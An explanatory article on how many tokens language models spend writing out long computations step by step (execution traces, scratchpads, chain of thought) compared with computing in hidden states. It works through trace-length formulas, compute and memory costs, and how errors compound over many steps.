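# The token cost of writing out long computations step by step, compared with computing in hidden states

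## Where a language model can keep its intermediate results

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Some questions require a long calculation, such as adding up a column of figures or following a program through a thousand rounds of a loop. The model has to keep the partial results somewhere until later steps need them. It can write each one out as text and look back at it, or it can hold them in the numbers it computes internally and write only the answer. Written steps take time and money, and a long calculation may need a great many of them. Internal steps add no text, but the standard design allows only a limited number in a row, and people cannot read them directly.

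### Tokens, layers and hidden states

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design from which most current language models descend. A transformer processes text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Every token comes from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026). Anthropic estimates that a million tokens correspond to roughly 555,000 words for its newer Claude models and about 750,000 for older ones, so token counts from different models are only loosely comparable.

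The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers (8,192 in Llama 3 70B), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per position in the text and outputs a new one for each, using weights fixed during training. The vectors between input and output are the model's hidden states, and the numbers in them are its activations.

Inside a layer, attention carries information from one position to another. Each position computes three vectors of its own: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query at position i with the keys at position i and at all earlier positions, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

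output(i) = Σ w(i, j) · v(j), summed over all j ≤ i, with w(i, j) proportional to exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. Positions whose keys match the query well contribute much more to the sum than the others. Real models run many such computations in parallel, in units called heads. After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately.

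A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. It produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the next pass on the result. A reply of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 passes.

Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so appending a token doesn't change the earlier keys and values. Software stores them in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them on every pass. With the dimensions Serret lists, Llama 3 70B stores 2 × 80 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 = 163,840 numbers for each token. The cache gives the model no extra steps of computation, because the model could recompute everything in it from the tokens already in the text.

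The context window is the maximum length of the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response so far. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* gives this length as up to a million tokens, depending on the model.

### Why one pass has a fixed depth

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, whether the prompt is ten tokens long or a thousand. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) describes the forward pass as a circuit that gets wider with a longer input but never deeper. A hidden state can draw only on the layer below it, so information moves up one layer at a time and reaches the top after 80 layers.

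What happens next depends on the token. In a transformer, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, written tokens are the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. Once the model has written a token, something that the top layer worked out becomes an input to the bottom layer, and another 80 layers can build on it. A thousand written tokens thus put 80,000 layers in sequence. (A layer is more than one elementary operation, and on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' way of counting, the sum inside attention gets slightly deeper as the text grows. But nothing in the pass expands to suit a harder question.)

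A loop in a program may need any number of steps in sequence. For example, a loop might repeatedly square a number, add 1, and keep the last ten digits. Starting from 7, it gives 50, then 2,501, then 6,255,002. Each value is calculated from the one before it, and there is no obvious shortcut to the thousandth. To find that value in one pass through 80 layers, a model would need to compute more than twelve rounds per layer on average.

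The number of rounds in a loop is an upper bound on the sequential steps it needs, and many loops need fewer, sometimes far fewer. One example program in *Learning to Execute* (2014), by Zaremba and Sutskever, adds 920 to a variable eight times, but a single multiplication does the same job. For work that really is sequential, the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) mentions letting the number of layers grow with the input or giving the model a scratchpad, which is text where it writes intermediate results before its answer.

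### Adding eight numbers in three ways

Suppose the task is to add 4, 9, 2, 7, 5, 1, 8 and 6. The total is 42.

To add 4, 9, 2, 7, 5, 1, 8 and 6, a model that keeps its intermediate results in written tokens writes the running totals 13, 15, 22, 27, 28, 36 and 42. Each forward pass only has to do one addition, because the previous total is already in the text. This takes at least one token per total, and more if the model writes out "4 + 9 = 13" in full. A list of 800 numbers needs about a hundred times as many tokens.

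If the model writes nothing down, the work has to fit into the activations of a single pass. Keeping a running total would use up one layer after another while most positions sit idle, so it is better to add in pairs. In the first layer, the model computes 4 + 9 = 13, 2 + 7 = 9, 5 + 1 = 6 and 8 + 6 = 14 at the same time, at different positions. The second layer forms 22 and 20, and the third forms 42. This still takes seven additions, but only three rounds. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n rounds (the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1, rounded up), which is ten rounds for a thousand numbers and twenty for a million. This pairing is idealised, since attention can also average over all eight positions at once, and a trained network may well find some other route. But it shows that a single pass is good at doing many things in parallel and is limited by its number of layers,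 since a model with three layers of this sort can add at most eight numbers.

The remaining possibility is to send hidden states back through the same layers before the model outputs a token. If one block of layers performs one round of pairing, running it three times gives 42, and running it ten times handles 1,024 numbers with no additional weights. Models built this way are called looped transformers, and according to *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026), the design has begun to scale to general-purpose language modelling. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) covers both looped transformers and a related method called Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"). A looped transformer recomputes the hidden states at every position on each round, while Coconut feeds the final hidden state in where the vector for the next token would normally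 go.

Xu and Sato also generalize the eight-number example. Any such computation has a size, the total number of elementary operations, and a depth, the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. The paired sum has size seven and depth three. Written steps can carry out a computation one operation at a time, in a number of steps proportional to its size. Repeated layers can carry it out one level at a time, in a number of rounds proportional to its depth, provided the model is wide enough to hold a whole level at once. The saving is large for a broad, shallow computation, but there is hardly any for a loop in which each iteration needs the result of the previous one, because its size and depth are nearly the same.

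### Notation for growth

Computer scientists compare methods by how quickly the computing resources they need grow with the size of the input, n. Differences that are small for a short input become large for a long one.

| Growth | Example | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, O(1) | layers in an 80-layer model | 80 | 80 |
| Logarithmic, O(log n) | rounds of adding in pairs | 3 | 4 |
| Linear, O(n) | one written token for each item in a list | 8 | 16 |
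| Quadratic, O(n²) | comparing every item with every item | 64 | 256 |
| Exponential, O(2ⁿ) | trying every possible selection of items | 256 | 65,536 |

A token count is O(n) if, for all large enough n, it is at most some fixed multiple of n (an upper bound), and Ω(n), read "omega of n", if it is at least some fixed positive multiple of n (a lower bound). For example, a written calculation of 3n + 10 tokens is O(n) because it takes at most 4n tokens once n reaches 10, and it is also Ω(n) because it always takes at least 3n. The notation ignores constant factors, so 3n tokens and 300n tokens are both O(n), even though the second is 100 times as many.

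Upper bounds are usually easier to prove than lower bounds. A single method that uses O(n) tokens shows that O(n) tokens are enough for a problem, but a proof that the problem needs Ω(n) tokens has to rule out every method that uses fewer, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### Four quantities that people confuse

"Cost" can mean the number of tokens a model generates, the number it holds in context, the arithmetic it performs or the time it takes. These often rise and fall together, so they are easy to conflate.

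From the second turn of a conversation, the number of tokens a model has generated can differ from the number still in its context. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, describes a conversation in which the system discards the model's reasoning after each step and carries forward only the input and the visible output. Customers still pay for the discarded tokens. Anthropic's interface keeps earlier reasoning by default for its newer models and removes it for some older ones. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens and replies in 200 has generated 10,200 tokens, but at the next turn its context may include all of them or only the 200 in the reply.

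A KV cache reduces the arithmetic a language model does without changing the tokens it outputs. According to Serret, the total work of attention over N tokens is proportional to N³ if the model recomputes everything on each pass, and to N² with a KV cache. For a thousand tokens, that is a billion units of work without the cache and a million with it.

Time depends on how much of the arithmetic can run in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues compared their attention layer with the recurrent layer of older networks, which processes text one position at a time. With n positions and vectors of length d, attention needs on the order of n² · d operations and the recurrent layer n · d². At n = 1,000 and d = 512, attention does about twice the work, with 512 million operations against 262 million. But it needs only a constant number of sequential operations, while the recurrent layer needs about a thousand.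 Xu and Sato make a similar argument about written steps and loops. A looped transformer performs more arithmetic per round but makes fuller use of parallel hardware, while a model that writes tokens with a KV cache performs little arithmetic per step and spends much of its time fetching stored numbers from memory. They conclude that the delay per step is comparable, so they compare the two methods by counting steps against rounds.

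### How the scratchpad came about

Before transformers existed, Zaremba and Sutskever trained a recurrent network to read a short Python program character by character and output the number the program would print. The network had to keep all intermediate values in its hidden state. Because it read the program only once and had limited memory, they used only programs that run in linear time and constant memory, and they ruled out nested loops.

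By 2021, transformers could write simple programs but often failed to predict their output. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) partly blamed how the task was posed, because a model asked for the result directly must do the whole computation in one forward pass, however difficult it is. Without changing the architecture, they trained the model on examples that included the intermediate steps, so that it would write those steps into a scratchpad before giving the result. To add 29 and 57, for instance, the model writes the 6 and the carried 1 before it writes the 8.

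Nye and colleagues expected a scratchpad to have several benefits. The model could spend as long as each problem required, and it could look back at earlier results in the text instead of keeping them all in activations. Small errors might also accumulate less, because writing a token turns a vague internal value into one definite symbol. People could read the scratchpad, find common mistakes and revise the format. They tested the idea on addition, polynomials and Python programs. The main limitation they named was that many problems need a very long scratchpad, and their models could generate only 512 tokens.

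Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, dropped the special training. They put a few worked examples into the prompt, each with its reasoning written in ordinary sentences, and sufficiently large models imitated the pattern on new questions. They called the intermediate text a "chain of thought", a term that now covers almost any reasoning a model writes before it answers, including scratchpads. They gave some of the same reasons as Nye and colleagues for writing out intermediate steps: harder problems get more computation, and people can see how the model may have reached its answer. They added that fully describing the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

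Developers then began training models to write out their steps without being prompted. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a progression from training on annotated reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for a correct final answer and develops its own way of getting there. Nye and colleagues had suggested a similar approach in 2021, but with a reward that would shrink as the scratchpad grew. According to OpenAI's guide from the time of GPT-5.5, the reasoning for a single response can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic, can generate up to 128,000 tokens in one request, about 250 times the limit that Nye and colleagues worked with.

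## How many tokens a written execution trace takes

An execution trace is a record of the steps a program runs and the values of its variables after each step. It is the most literal form of scratchpad, and anyone who can run the program can work out the length of its trace before a model writes any of it. In the format that Nye and colleagues taught their models, each step consists of the line of code that ran, copied out in full, and a list of the local variables with their current values. The number of tokens in the whole trace is therefore

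T = S × (c + V · ℓ)

Here S is the number of lines the program executes, c is the average number of tokens in a line of code, V is the number of variables written out after each line, and ℓ is the average number of tokens in one variable's name and value. A line that runs a hundred times counts a hundred times, so S can be far larger than the number of lines in the program. *DuET* (2026), which compares ways of predicting a program's output, also counts one step per executed line.

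*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) reports how many tokens each step of a trace takes. CWM (Code World Model) is a 32-billion-parameter model that the team trained to write traces of Python programs. On CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, a line of code averaged 11.2 tokens and the variables after it 11.7, or about 23 tokens per step. On a broader collection of functions, the averages were 10.0 and 18.8, or about 29 per step. A trace in the 2021 format would usually take more tokens, because CWM writes an ellipsis in place of any value that hasn't changed.

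### A while loop, line by line

One of the small programs in the 2021 paper doubles a number twice. With simpler names, it looks like this:

```
def double(x):
    x = x + 0
    k = 2
    while k > 0:
        k = k - 1
        x = x * 2
    return x

output = double(8)
```

The variable k counts down the iterations that remain. The function has six lines below its heading, but running it takes ten steps:

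| Step | Line that runs | x | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = x + 0 | 8 | |
| 2 | k = 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | while k > 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | k = k - 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | x = x * 2 | 16 | 1 |
| 6 | while k > 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 7 | k = k - 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 8 | x = x * 2 | 32 | 0 |
| 9 | while k > 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | return x | 32 | |

Two iterations need three checks of the condition, since the program has to check once more to find out that the loop is over. Now replace the 2 with any number N. The first two lines still run once, the condition runs N + 1 times, the two lines inside the loop run N times each, and the return line runs once:

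2 + (N + 1) + 2N + 1 = 3N + 4

The traces in the paper also include the line that defines the function and the line that calls it, for a total of 3N + 6 lines, or twelve for the program above. Each extra iteration adds three lines. At 23 tokens per line, a thousand iterations take about 69,000 tokens, as long as the values stay short.

The length of the program is a poor guide to the length of its trace. Changing the 2 to 1000000 adds six characters to the program but lengthens the trace from ten lines to just over three million. Each additional digit multiplies the number of iterations by about ten, so the trace can grow exponentially with the length of the program.

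For some programs, it isn't obvious from the input how many iterations will be needed. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, used a function that repeatedly halves a whole number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and counts the rounds it takes to reach 1. The trace had 353 steps for a starting value of 103 and 619 steps for 3,038, which is almost thirty times as large. A program that imitates a four-bit binary counter produced a trace of 14,055 steps when given the same 3,038.

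### Changing one thing at a time

Nesting loops multiplies the number of steps. If an outer loop runs n times, and each time an inner loop runs its single line n times, that line runs n² times. Adding the lines that control the two loops gives 2n² + 2n + 1 steps. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, found this pattern among the programs that made CWM run out of tokens when traces were limited to 8,000. In Rahmani's example, the outer loop goes through the characters of a text, and for each one the inner loop goes from that character to the end. With one line in the inner loop, a text of n characters takes n² + 3n + 1 steps. At 23 tokens per step, 8,000 tokens would be enough for a text of 17 characters.

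Straight-line code, which has no loops or branches, runs each line once, so a program of L lines takes L steps. The length of a full trace, which lists every variable after each step, also depends on the number of variables. *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on straight-line programs of 10 to 50 lines with a fixed number of variables, for example five. With five variables, a full trace of a 50-line program contains at most 250 values. If every line instead creates a new variable, the trace contains 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 values. For L lines, the total is L(L + 1)/2, which grows quadratically with the length of the program.

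Longer numbers also make each step longer. A counter that goes up to N has only about log₁₀ N digits, so seven digits are enough to count to a million. Other values grow much faster. In the while loop above, x doubles every time, and after a thousand iterations it has 302 digits. If each digit is one token and every line reprints x, the trace contains more than 450,000 digits of x alone. The number of tokens grows quadratically with N, even though the number of lines grows linearly. A tokenizer that packs three digits into a token would cut the total to about a third, but the growth would still be quadratic.

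Lists also make traces longer. If one of the variables is a list of n items, a full trace copies out all n items at every step, so a loop that visits each item once produces n² copied items. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, compared traces of standalone functions with traces from complete software projects. For the same number of steps, the project traces were generally longer, mainly because the programs held more and larger variables. They add that writing out very large or complex objects as text is infeasible.

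### Bubble sort and the Tower of Hanoi

Bubble sort is a simple method of putting a list in order. It goes through the list comparing each item with its neighbour and swaps the two if they are in the wrong order. The first pass makes n − 1 comparisons and carries the largest item to the end. The next pass can ignore that item and makes n − 2 comparisons, and so on down to one:

(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2

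If a model traces bubble sort by reprinting the list after every comparison, and each item takes one token, then ten items need 45 comparisons and 45 × 10 = 450 item tokens. A hundred items need 4,950 comparisons and 495,000 item tokens. Making the list ten times as long makes the trace 1,100 times as long, because there are more steps and each step is longer. Counting only item tokens, a model that can write at most 128,000 tokens could trace the sort for 63 items but not for 64.

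These figures apply to one algorithm in one format. Writing only the two items being compared at each step would cut the trace for the hundred-item list to 9,900 item tokens, and faster sorting algorithms make fewer comparisons. Finding the minimum number of tokens needed by any method is a separate and harder problem.

The Tower of Hanoi is worse. The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player must first move the n − 1 disks above it to the spare peg, then move the largest disk, then move the n − 1 disks back on top of it. *The Tower of Hanoi* (2025) writes this as a recursion for the smallest number of moves:

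M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Adding one to both sides gives M(n) + 1 = 2(M(n − 1) + 1). Since M(1) + 1 = 2, it follows that M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) assumes about five tokens per move, so writing out the Tower of Hanoi solution for twenty disks takes over five million tokens. Each additional disk roughly doubles the total. Some tests also require the model to repeat the full list of moves so far at every step, which makes the total quadratic in the number of moves. For ten disks, that is 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,023), or about 2.6 million tokens instead of 5,115. Anyone testing models on the puzzle therefore has to distinguish failures of reasoning from running out of tokens.

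In the sorting example, the answer is just the short sorted list at the end, and everything before it is working. In the Tower of Hanoi, the moves are the answer, so a model that has to list them all must still write out 2ⁿ − 1 moves even if it computes them in hidden states.

| Program | Quantity in the trace | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| While loop with n iterations | 3n + 4 lines | 34 | 304 |
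| Two nested loops of n, one-line body | 2n² + 2n + 1 lines | 221 | 20,201 |
| n straight lines, each adding a variable | n(n + 1)/2 values | 55 | 5,050 |
| Bubble sort of n items | n²(n − 1)/2 items | 450 | 495,000 |
| Tower of Hanoi with n disks | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | 1,023 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

### How much work fits into one step

This assumes that a step is one line of source code, but some lines do far more than others. Python has a built-in command that sorts a whole list in one line, where bubble sort takes thousands of steps, so the trace is much shorter. The computer still does the sorting, and a model tracing the program has to produce the sorted list without writing any steps in between.

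Rahmani tried the opposite, on programs that CWM had got wrong. CWM often made mistakes when a single line searched a text for a character, partly because its tokens group several characters together, which obscures each character's position. Rahmani rewrote such lines as loops that look at one character at a time, and split complicated expressions into several lines. Accuracy on CruxEval rose from 85.0% to 90.4%. But each character now took at least one step, and the traces for long texts became too long to fit.

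A trace of any Python program can use steps smaller than a line, because Python translates each source line into several simpler instructions, known as bytecode, before running it. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained some models to predict the program's state after each line and others to predict it after each instruction. On CruxEval, the line-by-line model needed 8.3 steps on average and the instruction-by-instruction model needed 38.8. On a set of programs with nested loops, the averages were 73.8 and 351.3. In both cases, that is almost five instructions per line.

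Smaller steps were easier to get right. On CruxEval, the instruction-level model predicted 98.8% of individual states perfectly, against 96.3% for the line-level model. But it had to predict almost five times as many states in a row correctly, and the two models ended up with nearly the same share of correct final answers, 73.5% and 73.3%. Smaller steps did help on the programs with nested loops, where the instruction-level model scored 78.5% against 73.1%. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues explain this difference by noting that calculations in the nested loops break down into several instructions, while many of the errors on CruxEval came from built-in text operations that bytecode doesn't divide any further.

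### The experiments of 2021

Nye and colleagues could test only short scratchpads because of their 512-token limit. They began with addition, training models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits and testing them on new sums of the same lengths and on sums with nine and ten digits. Models with a scratchpad solved the problems above a certain size, but models that had to give the answer directly failed even at the largest size. On nine and ten digits, the scratchpad models improved steadily with size, while the direct models failed completely.

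The scratchpad models apparently did better because they wrote out the steps while solving the problem, rather than because their training examples contained more information. To check this, Nye and colleagues took a model that had learned with a scratchpad and trained it further to answer without one. The earlier scratchpad training made no significant difference.

The addition scratchpad shows the growth described above on a small scale. Each line repeats the digits still to be added and the digits of the answer so far. For two d-digit numbers, the first line has 2d digits and each later line has one fewer, down to d. The total, excluding carries and the final answer, is 3d(d + 1)/2 digits, which is 9 for two-digit numbers, 108 for eight-digit numbers and 165 for ten-digit numbers. Long addition takes d steps, but writing it out this way takes a number of tokens proportional to d².

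For polynomials, the model wrote the value of each term before adding them up. The remaining experiments used execution traces. The first set of programs was synthetic, with small whole numbers, simple while loops and if statements, and was split into 400 programs for training and 200 for testing. The second came from MBPP, a set of a thousand short programming problems with solutions written by people. An MBPP task counted as solved only if the model gave the right output for all three test inputs.

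| Task | How the model learned | Direct prediction | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | fine-tuning | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Synthetic Python | examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Synthetic Python | fine-tuning | 20% | 41.5% |
| MBPP | fine-tuning on 374 tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| MBPP | the same tasks with 17,000 generated programs | 5.1% | 17.3% |
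| MBPP | the generated programs and two further datasets | | 26.6% |

The 26.5% figure depends on lenient marking. Models that had only seen examples in the prompt kept giving the result the wrong variable name, and they would have scored about zero under the original marking rule. The fine-tuned result, 41.5% against 20%, doesn't have this problem.

Nye and colleagues kept only the 212 of 500 MBPP test tasks whose traces fitted into 512 tokens for all three inputs. At CWM's average of 23 tokens per line, 512 tokens would hold about 22 lines, or five iterations of the while loop above. The MBPP results therefore cover only short executions and can't show how scratchpads would have done on most of the benchmark.

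Scratchpads also needed a lot of training data. Direct prediction did better with 374 tasks to learn from. Nye and colleagues then had a model write many more programs for the same tasks, ran them all, and trained on the results, including those from programs that failed to solve their task. This tripled the scratchpad score to 17.3% and halved the direct-prediction score to 5.1%. The best scratchpad result, 26.6%, came after further training on 670,904 traces of programs people had submitted to coding competitions and about nine million examples of single lines of code. They report no direct-prediction model trained on that additional data, so the fairest comparison is between the 17.3% and 5.1% scores.

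They also compared the traces with what the programs had done. The model trained on 374 tasks gave the right output for 24.6% of the individual test inputs but wrote a fully correct trace for only 6.7%, so most of its right answers followed at least one wrong step. For the best model the figures were 46.0% and 41.9%, so nearly all of its right answers followed a correct trace. However, the training made the best model worse at writing programs. It solved 54% of MBPP tasks, compared with 62% for the original model.

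### Models trained on traces since 2021

Developers have since trained models on many more traces, and longer ones. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens and trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 300,000 Python functions, each run on several inputs. On CruxEval, the model got 78.7% of outputs right with a full trace and 49.3% with direct prediction.

CruxEval programs execute only about eleven lines, and even the nested loops that Armengol-Estapé and colleagues selected from MBPP rarely executed more than a hundred. On the halving-and-tripling function, whose runs they could make as long as they liked, direct prediction and a trace with the full history each got four of nine inputs right. The 14,055-step run of the binary counter would have taken more than 300,000 tokens as one continuous text. Their model completed it only because it replaced the old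 state with the new one at each step instead of keeping the whole history. This is one of several ways to shorten what a model has to write or reread.

The training data for CWM included traces of more than 120 million functions. For solutions to competition problems, the team dropped any trace with more than 10,000 steps. At 29 tokens per step, a trace of that length would take about 290,000 tokens, more than twice CWM's context length. Few benchmark programs have traces nearly that long. Rahmani's limit of 8,000 tokens cut off the trace for 0.8% of the examples from CruxEval and 4.1% of those from HumanEval, another set of short programs. In these cases the model may have made no mistakes before it ran out of tokens.

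A model can use more tokens reasoning about a program in ordinary language than writing a step-by-step trace. On CruxEval, CWM's traces averaged 497 tokens, while its ordinary-language reasoning averaged 1,164 and led to more correct answers (94.3% against 87.7%). In ordinary language a model can skip routine steps, but it can also explain, check and repeat itself, and on short programs these additions evidently take more tokens than the skipped steps would have.

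In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models to trace programs in ordinary language, including programs the models had written themselves. An interpreter would run most of these programs faster and without errors. But running a program can require installing other software, isolating untrusted code or waiting for hours, and some code is too incomplete to run.

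Researchers recorded real executions of about 30 million functions and used a language model to turn each record into an explanation. Training a different model, with seven billion parameters, on these explanations raised its CruxEval score from 48.5% to 75.5%. They then used reinforcement learning on competition programs, with a reward of +1 if the model predicted the output correctly and −1 if it didn't.

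The models used this skill in two ways. In self-verification, a model writes several solutions to a problem, predicts what each would output on the example tests, and submits the one it expects to pass the most. In self-fixing, it writes one solution, predicts the outputs, and revises the program if they don't match. On one set of competition problems, a version of CWM trained for self-fixing solved 63.2%, compared with 60.8% for a version trained only to solve problems. With real test results in place of predictions, it solved 65.3%. Simulated execution thus gave about half the improvement of real execution, though the self-fixing models could also make up to ten attempts.

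The explanations don't always follow the formula for T, because they can abbreviate repetitive steps. One published example follows a loop over the list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The explanation goes through the first two iterations individually and covers the other three together. It suggests that a running value went up by one each time, when it stayed at 1. The final answer is still correct, and Maimon and colleagues filtered the explanations only by whether the final output was right, so a trace can be wrong in the part it abbreviates and still end up in the training data.

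Dividing a program into lines also doesn't help when a single line is hard to compute. Maimon and colleagues name multiplying large numbers and computing logarithms as the main weakness of simulated execution. A model that can't do such an operation in one step would have to write out the intermediate calculation, which adds tokens to the trace.

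## What each further token costs in compute and reliability

The ten-thousandth token of a trace takes more compute than the first, because the model has more earlier text to process. A longer trace also gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and a single wrong step can make every later step wrong.

### Attention, weights and memory

For each new token, attention makes one comparison with every position so far. After an input of n tokens, the first new token needs about n comparisons, the next needs n + 1, and so on. With a KV cache, writing T tokens takes about

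nT + T²/2

comparisons. After an input of 1,000 tokens, writing 1,000 more takes 1.5 million comparisons and writing 10,000 takes 60 million. Ten times as many tokens need forty times as many comparisons.

Unless the trace is very long, most of the arithmetic for each new token comes from applying the model's weights rather than from attention. Applying the weights takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, however much text came before. For a model the size of Llama 3 70B, that is 140 billion operations per token. Attention takes about 2.6 million operations for each earlier token, across all 64 heads in each of the 80 layers. It therefore requires as much arithmetic as the weights only when about 53,000 tokens precede the new one.

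| Tokens written after an input of 1,000 | Comparisons | Attention (trillion operations) | Weights (trillion operations) | KV cache at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 million | 4 | 140 | 0.7 GB |
| 10,000 | 60 million | 157 | 1,400 | 3.6 GB |
| 100,000 | 5.1 billion | 13,400 | 14,000 | 33 GB |

The cache grows by about a third of a megabyte per token if each number takes two bytes. Several users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache, so long traces reduce the number of conversations a machine can handle at once.

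The model also has to generate tokens one after another. For each token, the hardware reads all the weights from memory, a total of 140 GB at two bytes per weight. A machine that reads ten terabytes a second needs 14 milliseconds for this, so 10,000 tokens take at least 140 seconds. Reading a 33 GB cache adds about three milliseconds per token.

Providers usually charge by the token, so the price customers pay rises only linearly with the number of tokens. The context limit has no effect until the text reaches it, and then the model has to stop, even if it is one step from the answer.

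### When every step has to be right

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. The chance that all T steps are right is p^T. For p = 0.999, that is about 37% over 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% over 10,000.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to find the longest task a model can finish with a given success rate s:

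H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the task can be 693 steps long, and at 99.99%, about 6,900. Improving from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the longest feasible task ten times as long, though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is.

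Real errors are not always independent. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained models to write execution traces, and the results on CruxEval allow a rough check of the formula. It uses each model's share of correct states and average number of steps to predict the share of correct answers. It predicts 73% for the line-by-line model, which scored 73.3%, but only 63% for the instruction-by-instruction model, which scored 73.5%. Errors may have been concentrated in a few difficult programs, and some wrong states may not have affected the answer.

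Self-correction also improves reliability. If a model with p = 0.999 corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 10,000 stays wrong, and its chance of finishing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. But a mistake can make later mistakes more likely, and then the formula overestimates the chance of success.

### A running sum over many turns

Sinha and colleagues designed a task with only easy steps and nothing for the model to plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

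In one test, Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to give each new total without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is too high for a nearly perfect first turn.

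The models got worse at individual turns. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. To find the cause of the decline, they replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that were all correct or contained a chosen share of errors. Even after a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also got worse when the history contained mistakes.

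Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for being right, whereas ordinary training rewards it for continuing the text plausibly. The other is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked on each turn afresh. Models that didn't reason in writing also did better when shown only the most recent turns.

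Asking the models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks took so many tokens that the models ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once, asked for the sum, and looked for the largest number of words each model could handle with at least 80% accuracy. With direct prediction, none of the models tested got past six. With written reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean one uncorrected mistake in about 9,750 steps. These models all date from 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations.

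A transformer can in principle add a list of any length in a fixed number of layers, because attention can combine many positions at once, so this version of the task doesn't require written steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which probably needs more layers as the chain gets longer. Written reasoning again let the models handle much longer chains. How the tokens were used mattered as well as their number. When Gemma3-12B used the same number of tokens to produce many separate direct answers and submitted the most common one, it improved only slightly and did worse than with a single chain of thought.

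### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could control, letting the models write up to 64,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but its accuracy collapsed with somewhat more disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks and almost none with nine.

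The models reasoned more as the puzzles grew, then less near the point of collapse, although they had used only part of their token budget. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues saw these results as evidence of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

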